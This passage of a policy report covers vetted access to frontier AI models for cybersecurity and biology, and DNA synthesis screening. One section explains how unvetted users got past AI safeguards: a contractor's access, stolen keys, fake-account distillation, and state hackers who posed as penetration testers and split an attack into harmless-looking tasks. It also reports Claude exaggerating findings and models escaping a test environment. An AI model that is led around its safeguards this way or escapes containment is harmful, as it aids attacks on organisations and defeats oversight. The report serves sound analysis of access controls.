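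Having military clients calls for more caution about a company but does not automatically disqualify it. Anthropic worried that these clients might repurpose the capabilities or pass them on. A firm with a spotless record could therefore fail because of its clients. Government red teams have their own list of required evidence for Red Team Access.

The third ground lets Anthropic turn down an honest company in a country whose government might force the company to share. This is a sensible precaution against diversion, but such an applicant can do nothing about it. Anthropic published no list of countries and no threshold for any of these grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used them.

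Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days. Those who apply for a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Glasswing's results come from several counts that cover different software. Anthropic surveyed its partners about what they had found, and separately scanned open-source software and reported flaws to the maintainers. It publishes totals for the open-source work on a dashboard and individual findings in a ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has analysed the ledger, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

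| Count | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Glasswing partners, April to July | No separate figure | At least 129,000 | No total |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 37,966 candidates by November 2 | 5,500 by October 6 | 629 by November 2 |
| Garrity's analysis of the ledger, as of November 2 | 7,349 published | 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 217 |

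The largest figure, 129,000, is the hardest to check. It comes from a subset of partners, and Anthropic called it a likely undercount. According to The Hacker News, more than 33,000 of the confirmed flaws from the survey and Anthropic's own scans were of high or critical severity, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times greater. Todd noted that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The survey therefore does not show how much safer their software became.

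The open-source figures are easier to scrutinize. A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that Claude has reported but no one has yet checked. In a May 22 update, Anthropic wrote that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4%).

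Garrity compares the 217 fixes in the ledger with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, according to its dashboard. That rate, about 12%, is still low.

Timing explains part of the shortfall. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before it publishes a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update their software. The public record therefore lags behind the work, which may also help explain why the ledger has fewer fixes than the dashboard. But Glasswing was seven months old in November, and the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while 4,613 findings became public.

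Anthropic does not have enough people to check the findings. By October 8, it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It then launched OSS Scanner, a free tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all findings.

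This speeds up reporting by moving work to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By November 6 he had reviewed 34, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low in severity. This result is far worse than the 90.6% from May, but it comes from only one project, and specialists had selected and checked the May reports.

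Waiting also has a downside, since other people find the same flaws. In September, VulnCheck counted 18 published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected to how little Anthropic had shown. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. The ledger now lets outsiders check some of the open-source claims, but the partners' results remain private.

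Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. According to Todd, attackers exploited AI-discovered flaws at about the same rate as other flaws in the first half of 2026, and most flaws never attract an attack. The low number therefore doesn't show that restricted access prevented attacks.

When Anthropic launched a wider security effort on October 8, it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. This weakens the original argument for withholding Mythos, because a head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. The partners may have fixed many, but few have published figures. In open-source software, most of the known flaws were still unfixed in November, two months after OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical" for hacking.

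### Blocked researchers and smaller firms

In the meantime, people outside Glasswing complained that Anthropic's public models interrupted their work and that the best model went to large companies, some of which were their competitors.

In May, a writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyse malware that was searching Claude Code's folder for login details. Claude Code refused and linked to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program.

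A German administrator hit a similar block in September. Van de Meer (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and a weaker model took over. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. The administrator completed the application the same day. Anthropic had warned that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still be blocked.

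The complaint about competition is harder to settle. Axios argued in June that access to models had become an advantage in the security business, alongside talent and data, and that AI companies now helped decide who had that access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing launch partners, sell security products, and a small rival could not apply for Mythos on equal terms, however good its staff were.

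The October tiers address much of the first complaint. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, with a decision usually due in two days. Small hospitals, local utilities and smaller security firms can also apply. Defense Access includes Anthropic's newest general models, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak Blue makes no difference to that company's newest ones. The price of Mythos has also fallen, from $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written in April to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

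Smaller testing firms without a well-known credential can still qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for at least a year, publish information about their services, employ two certified testers and provide redacted proof of recent work. A freelance tester without a registered business cannot apply, although the larger competitors that do much of this work use the same tools and methods as freelancers.

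Firms that sell to customers still need a second approval for each service. In August, Anthropic was already working with selected partners to build Mythos 5 into their products, but under its early October rules, other firms could only express interest in offering such products. Anthropic has since opened applications for constrained defensive products and aims to decide on them in about a week. A small firm whose product lets customers question the model directly still cannot offer it with reduced safeguards.

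## How restricted access reached people who were not vetted

In 2025 and 2026, people Anthropic had not approved got past its restrictions in at least three ways. Members of an online group used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Chinese AI labs, which Anthropic does not sell to, used Claude through thousands of fake accounts. Hackers working for a state told Claude they were security firm employees testing defences.

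Only the Mythos case involved a model reserved for vetted organisations. The labs and the state hackers used models on general sale. Their methods still matter for vetted access because a vetting programme also has to verify applicants' identities and their stated reasons for wanting the model.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, relying on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

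A longer extract from Bloomberg's report, posted on Slashdot, describes the group's members as people who look for information about unreleased AI models. One person involved had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them for another company, and the group used this permission and information from elsewhere to reach Mythos. The group said it had stuck to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and had avoided security questions so that Anthropic would not notice. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

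Anthropic confirmed much less, saying on April 22 that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its vendors, the outside companies that help it develop models. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems. In its statement, Anthropic did not say who the users were or what they had asked the model to do.

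*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so the unauthorised use lasted at least about two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming" such access, which suggests that it may not have detected the access itself. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

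Some later evidence fits the group's claim that it did no harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models. But Anthropic can only report what it detects, and this group had chosen its tasks to avoid detection.

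The Next Web called the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. But Anthropic decides which models a vendor's staff can use. If the group's account is right, permission granted for contract work also gave access to a model meant for about 50 organisations.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought that if a random online forum had got in, China must have already, but this was a guess. His point about numbers is reasonable, although this leak came through a vendor, not one of the Glasswing partners he was counting. A list of approved customers therefore leaves out some of the people who can reach a restricted model.

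Failures at outside companies have let models out as well as letting unvetted people in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, got out of a third party's misconfigured test environment and into real computer systems.

### Stolen keys and attacks on suppliers

At least one criminal group also tried to reach a restricted model through suppliers. According to Anthropic's September report, this Russian-speaking group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It then broke into an AI vendor's system for automated evaluations and stole the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. From the same infrastructure, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

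The group said it wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that other groups have also looked for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

Criminals have had more success with stolen keys to ordinary models. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and their suppliers, entirely on stolen keys. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A stolen key gives attackers free computing and helps hide their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

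A key from a customer with reduced safeguards would be even more useful to a thief, who would get permissions that only the customer had been vetted for. Anthropic now makes approved security customers replace their keys every seven days, which would have cut the three-week attack short. It would have done less against the activist, who used software to find exposed keys and switch between them. By default, OpenAI requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from an approved network address. That may not stop thieves like the ShinyHunters affiliates, who stole keys during break-ins, because an intruder who is still inside the customer's network might be able to send requests from there.

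### Fake accounts in bulk

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On February 23, 2026, it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this ban. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

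The labs wanted the answers as training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Fortune (2026) described a debate over when such copying is theft and when it is standard industry practice. Opening accounts under false identities breaks Anthropic's access rules either way. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

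According to Anthropic, the labs used proxy services, which resell access to US models. One service ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent large numbers of similar requests about the same few skills. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

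Anthropic responded by improving detection and sharing what it knew with other AI companies. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programmes, the most common routes for setting up fake accounts. Fraudsters' use of security research programmes is a bad sign for vetted access, because it shows they had already learned to exploit arrangements made for defenders. Anthropic did not say whether any of the fake accounts had reduced safeguards.

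These measures did not end the campaigns. In a letter dated June 10 and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. The September report accused seven Chinese labs and gave much higher totals, including these:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fake accounts mentioned |
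|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June, according to Reuters, or in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs and supports export controls against China. Outsiders cannot easily check them, though Anthropic says industry partners saw some of the same activity in the February cases. Part of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

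Bans had little lasting effect on Alibaba. After Anthropic removed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so some people used Claude without knowing it. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. Even a perfect identity check on the account holder would not have revealed this user, which is one reason access programmes forbid reselling.

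Anthropic had not seen any distillation campaign against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Zhipu did try to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. This is good evidence that withholding an ability can frustrate someone who already has an account, at least until they find a less protected model.

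Distillation may also weaken the restriction indirectly. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking, even if the answers contain little about either subject. A lab could then come closer to the restricted abilities by training only on answers from the models Anthropic sells to everyone. Anthropic's safeguards would not carry over to the new model, and Anthropic could not control who used it.

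### Attackers who posed as defenders

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, confirmed a handful of break-ins.

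Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, which exploited the weakness Wybitul pointed out in filters that judge one question at a time.

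A real penetration tester could have given Claude the same explanation, and Claude had no independent way to check it. An attacker can keep trying until some wording works. An honest user may not know which wording a model will accept, and the students in Campbell and colleagues' competition data got more refusals when they mentioned their authority.

Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its report does not include a start date, so it is unclear how long the pretext had worked.

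Even a public record of security work does not prove good intentions. The September report mentions an attacker linked to ShinyHunters who claimed to have earned bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In a separate spying case, one of the hackers had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

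A testing firm can support its application for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a flaw. The credit is useful evidence of skill and excludes people who have only a cover story, but it is much weaker evidence of how a skilled applicant will behave unsupervised.

### What stricter vetting would have changed

The online group never applied for access to Mythos Preview, so stricter vetting of applicants would not have kept it out. Anthropic would have had to limit its contractors' access instead, for instance by giving each contractor only the models needed for a particular job and ending that access when the job was done.

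Identity checks would do more against fake accounts, since a proxy service would need thousands of identities that pass. The benefit depends on how much those identities cost. The Russian-speaking group that wanted the unreleased Claude model was also building up verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It used automation to complete some of the identity checks and, in separate phishing campaigns, hijacked sessions from people who had completed genuine checks. A service that sells access to large labs could probably afford similar methods, so checks would have to continue after an account opens.

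A stricter application process alone would have made no difference to the spying operation, because the attackers used a product on general sale. Vetting can help in such cases only if the public model refuses the work. Anthropic's October test suggests that its safeguards now block this work for users without approval, so an attacker with the same cover story would have to jailbreak the model or convince Anthropic's reviewers.

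Anthropic could detect the labs and the spies because they used Claude heavily and in unusual patterns. The group with access to Mythos sent ordinary requests, and its use became public because someone spoke to a journalist. Monitoring for dangerous requests will often miss an unauthorised user who makes none, and a more serious intruder could also send ordinary requests until they were ready to attack.

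## Vetted access to biology capabilities

After a hacking attack, the owner of a computer system can usually close the flaw, change the passwords and restore data from a backup, and software companies can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw. An engineered disease could kill people in many countries before anyone had a treatment. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a target in the body to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vaccines can arrive faster in an emergency, but they still have to be distributed.

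The head-start argument that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their cyber programmes is weaker for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can send out a patch, but a biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous has no equivalent fix, and the finding itself may help an attacker.

In other ways, biology is easier to vet. Turning an answer into a weapon takes materials and laboratory work, which gives others, such as the companies that make DNA to order, a second chance to stop it. Most professional biologists also work for institutions that already supervise dangerous research. In the US, institutional biosafety committees review certain experiments, mainly those with engineered genetic material. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, published a draft policy on August 19 that would strengthen these committees and extend the rules to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*,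 2026).

An AI company can ask whether an applicant has a committee that approves experiments, which is more informative than an ID. But the committee doesn't necessarily see what the staff ask a model, and it may never review work done entirely on a computer.

### How much biology the public models block

Legitimate research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

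In June, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5, the public version of the same model, could give a malicious user significant help they could not find elsewhere.

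Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic knew that this would affect many harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a more precise version of the classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it blocks, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks.

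The August improvement may have made a big difference to patients asking about blood tests, but it did little for researchers. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic did not say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

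OpenAI has published no comparable figure for its models. However, its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an arrangement for selected institutions, says the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

### OpenAI's programmes for life scientists

OpenAI has two main vetted-access programmes. Trusted Access for Biology Research gives access to its general models, and a separate programme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life science. GPT-Rosalind became available to selected US business customers on April 16, 2026, and to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11.

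The specialised model has skills that matter to drug companies. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new sequences. Using only the best attempt somewhat overstates the model's typical performance.

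OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, Discovery and Research. The table compares them with the programme for general models and with Anthropic's equivalent.

| Programme | Models | Permitted work | Monitoring and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models | The biology research described in the approved application | The customer names a person to oversee access and reports misuse within 24 hours |
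| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments | Stricter than for Research |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited group | Frontier biology | Less strict than for Discovery |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Professional research and development | Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default |

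All three OpenAI routes are for organisations, whereas an individual security worker can apply for Daybreak Blue. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI says it looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure setting where only approved staff can use the model. An employee authorised to represent the organisation applies, describes the research and goes through verification. An owner or administrator must then accept the terms.

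Users need more than membership of an approved workspace to use GPT-Rosalind. In large companies' workspaces, administrators can turn the model on for a chosen group and leave it off for other members. OpenAI permits only internal use, so customers cannot build the model into a product or share it with outsiders.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, approved uses may include vaccine development, public health, genomics and supervised teaching. The institution applying must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover the cost of any third party's claim that results from a breach.

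These conditions address the risk from insiders more than an identity check does. OpenAI still relies on the institution's own claim to meet them, at least until it asks for documents. Because OpenAI monitors the Research tier more lightly, it also relies more on its admission decision for the customers who can do the most.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic had no general route for biologists when it launched Fable 5. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research, while its other safeguards stayed in place. Only US organisations had access to the model then, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more US and foreign partners. By November, life scientists could apply for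 access to Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

Neither company's announcements give the number of organisations admitted. OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute among its early customers, and Anthropic wrote only that it had enrolled its "first participants".

Protein design gives some idea of what approved scientists gain. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, so designing a protein that attaches well is an early step in making a drug. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent its proposals to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%.

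But the weaker models are catching up. On a later protein design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An Opus model takes over when Fable declines a biology question, on the reasoning that Opus knows less. If Opus can do the work nearly as well as Mythos, Anthropic has to rely on Opus's safeguards to keep the skill from the public.

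Customers also give up some privacy. The 30-day retention rule lets Anthropic review a customer's requests for signs of misuse, but a drug company's requests may reveal what it plans to patent. Anthropic let some security customers keep their exemption from the rule but did not do the same for life scientists. They may have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned checks on data that customers store themselves.

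Scientific credentials do not show what someone intends to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's August post cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory could supply genuine identity documents, qualified staff and a biosafety committee, so institutional checks are much better at excluding a lone impostor than at excluding a government that controls the institution.

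### Biological design tools

Biological design tools, like chatbots, can contain dangerous knowledge of biology. They are specialised AI models, trained on data such as DNA sequences or protein structures, that predict how a molecule behaves or propose new molecules. Academic groups build many of these tools and publish the model files so that other scientists can check and extend the work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that also works on biological risks, has proposed managed access for these tools, with controls matched to the risk. A tool that could do little harm stays open to everyone, while the developer of a riskier one checks who the users are and why they need it. This is structured access applied to much smaller developers, such as university groups, which may not have the money to run a server for years or the staff to review applications.

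Few developers of biological models vetted their users when researchers last counted. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed about 375 biological models in its database and found that only around 3% had any safeguards. That figure includes measures such as excluding dangerous data from training, so the share that vetted users was probably smaller. The count is also nearly two years old, and it doesn't distinguish between harmless and dangerous tools that lack safeguards.

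A second survey, *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), dealt with that problem by rating the tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, selected 57 leading tools from more than 1,100 and rated each on how much its abilities could help someone do harm and how easily people could get and use it. They placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. Vetting may therefore be unnecessary for most design tools, but it can no longer restrict access to many of the tools that need it.

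Some developers leave dangerous data out of training instead of vetting users. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants. This protects against casual misuse, but a skilled user can download the weights and train the model further on the missing data.

General models make these tools easier to use. Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, connects to Evo 2 and to the structure prediction models Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, and accepts questions in plain language. In the protein design test, Mythos 5.1 also used tools that anyone can download. Restricting the general model therefore gives some protection even when the tool is open, because an attacker has to supply the expertise the model would have provided. The restriction does little against a trained computational biologist, who can already run the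 tools without help.

### Small laboratories and institutional sponsorship

The main objection to these restrictions is that they slow down medicine and favour large companies. Anthropic's own account supports the first claim. Its best public model was not usable for drug development at its June launch, and the company was still preparing access for scientists when it published *Claude accelerates protein design*, which reported results its staff had obtained partly with Mythos.

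It is hard to judge how much these restrictions have harmed patients. Blocked researchers could still use Opus, and a delay of a few months is short compared with the years a drug spends in development and trials. But OpenAI argues that gains in the earliest stages of research compound later, and the restricted models help most in those stages.

The second part of the objection has become more serious because the companies that control access also want to do biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*). A small biotech firm may therefore have to describe its research plans to a potential competitor and wait for approval, while that competitor's scientists already have the model.

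Large drug companies can meet the entry conditions more easily than small laboratories. They already have security teams, compliance officers and background checks, and they can afford to promise to cover other people's losses. A laboratory with five people may work just as carefully but have none of these.

Institutional sponsorship partly solves the problem of vetting individual researchers. A university or a senior scientist vouches for a small group and takes responsibility for how it uses the model. The university already knows its staff, runs a biosafety committee and can discipline people, so the AI company doesn't have to investigate every doctoral student. The sponsor has a reason to be careful if the whole laboratory would lose access because of one member's misuse.

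Under OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan, the principal investigator (the scientist who runs the laboratory) or a designated lead applies on behalf of a US university lab and controls who gets access. The seats are free but do not include API access, which a lab would need to run the model from its own software. Each group needs its own approval, because a university email address does not give every department access.

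Anthropic also uses principal investigators as sponsors to offer cheaper access to its ordinary products. Its discounted subscription for scientists, with 10,000 seats at first, is open to those who run a group at an academic or nonprofit institution. Its AI for Science programme gives free credits to researchers attached to an institution, after a check that the project could not enable harm. The programme does not include nonpublic models. Both schemes help poorly funded laboratories afford Claude, but neither gives them the abilities that Fable blocks.

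Sponsorship has the same weakness as any group approval, since a careless professor can admit someone whom the AI company would have refused. It also excludes people without a sponsor, such as independent researchers. A small firm with a business contract can apply to OpenAI in its own name, but a university cannot extend its approval to a start-up, because OpenAI limits access to internal work. Laboratories outside the US can't use the academic plan, so a small group at a Kenyan university, for example, would need its institution to qualify through the same route as Moderna.

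## Customer screening by DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers in the late 2000s, long before AI companies did. They sell to many of the same kinds of laboratories that now apply for access to biology models, and they can stop some misuse that an AI company misses.

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. A scientist who needs a particular gene orders its sequence online, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Scientists use such DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. In many parts of the world, short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). A typical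 gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

A few sequences belong to dangerous viruses or contain the instructions for a toxin. Viral genomes can be very short. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, while the human genome has 3 billion. In 2002, scientists built a poliovirus from its published sequence for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

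The essay was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points at which someone could try to stop a biological attack, including sales of pipettes and safety cabinets. They found none as promising as DNA orders. A seller can learn little about a buyer's plans from a pipette order, but a DNA order identifies the customer and the exact sequence they want.

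### One order, two checks

A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each requested DNA sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Five large suppliers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, when they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). ATUM, one of the suppliers, announced in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that members check the complete sequence of every order against a shared database of regulated pathogens.

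The supplier also checks the customer. Staff may look up the person's publications and employer and search sanctions lists. Elegen, a supplier that follows the IGSC procedure, says on its help page *Biosecurity Screening* that it verifies that every customer is a legitimate researcher doing beneficial work.

If the software flags the sequence, a person reviews the order. Some flagged sequences come from a listed organism but pose no known risk. In other cases, the supplier may ask what the DNA is for, or for proof that a biosafety committee has approved the work. A supplier that is still not satisfied refuses the order and may report it to the authorities. IGSC members may supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to verified government, university and industrial laboratories that do legitimate research, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. They may not sell these sequences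 to distributors or resellers.

Suppliers may check a customer much less thoroughly if the software does not flag the ordered sequence. For example, the first stage of the US government's 2024 framework required suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy only for flagged sequences. A dangerous sequence that the software missed could therefore go to a customer whom nobody had checked closely.

Suppliers have a financial reason to limit the customer check. Sequence screening is cheap, and some of the software is free. According to a study cited by IFP, checking a customer costs $14.04 with a human reviewer. That is 7–20% of the price of a single gene-length order. With AI assistance, the cost fell to $1.18 and the results were at least as accurate.

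### Which rules are binding

Screening was voluntary for most of its history. The IGSC had grown to 23 members by the time of EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). When they joined, suppliers had to demonstrate that they could screen, but the consortium did not require them to be tested again. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023.

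In April 2024, a White House framework added a financial incentive by requiring recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers attested to their own screening. They were to check stretches of 200 letters at first and 50 from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

President Trump interrupted this schedule on May 5, 2025, with an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. The replacement came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

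*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the policy's requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 letters or more. They must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and the institute will also test the suppliers.

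An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not require them to.

The table shows the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026. Most details of the foreign rules come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

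| Rule | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
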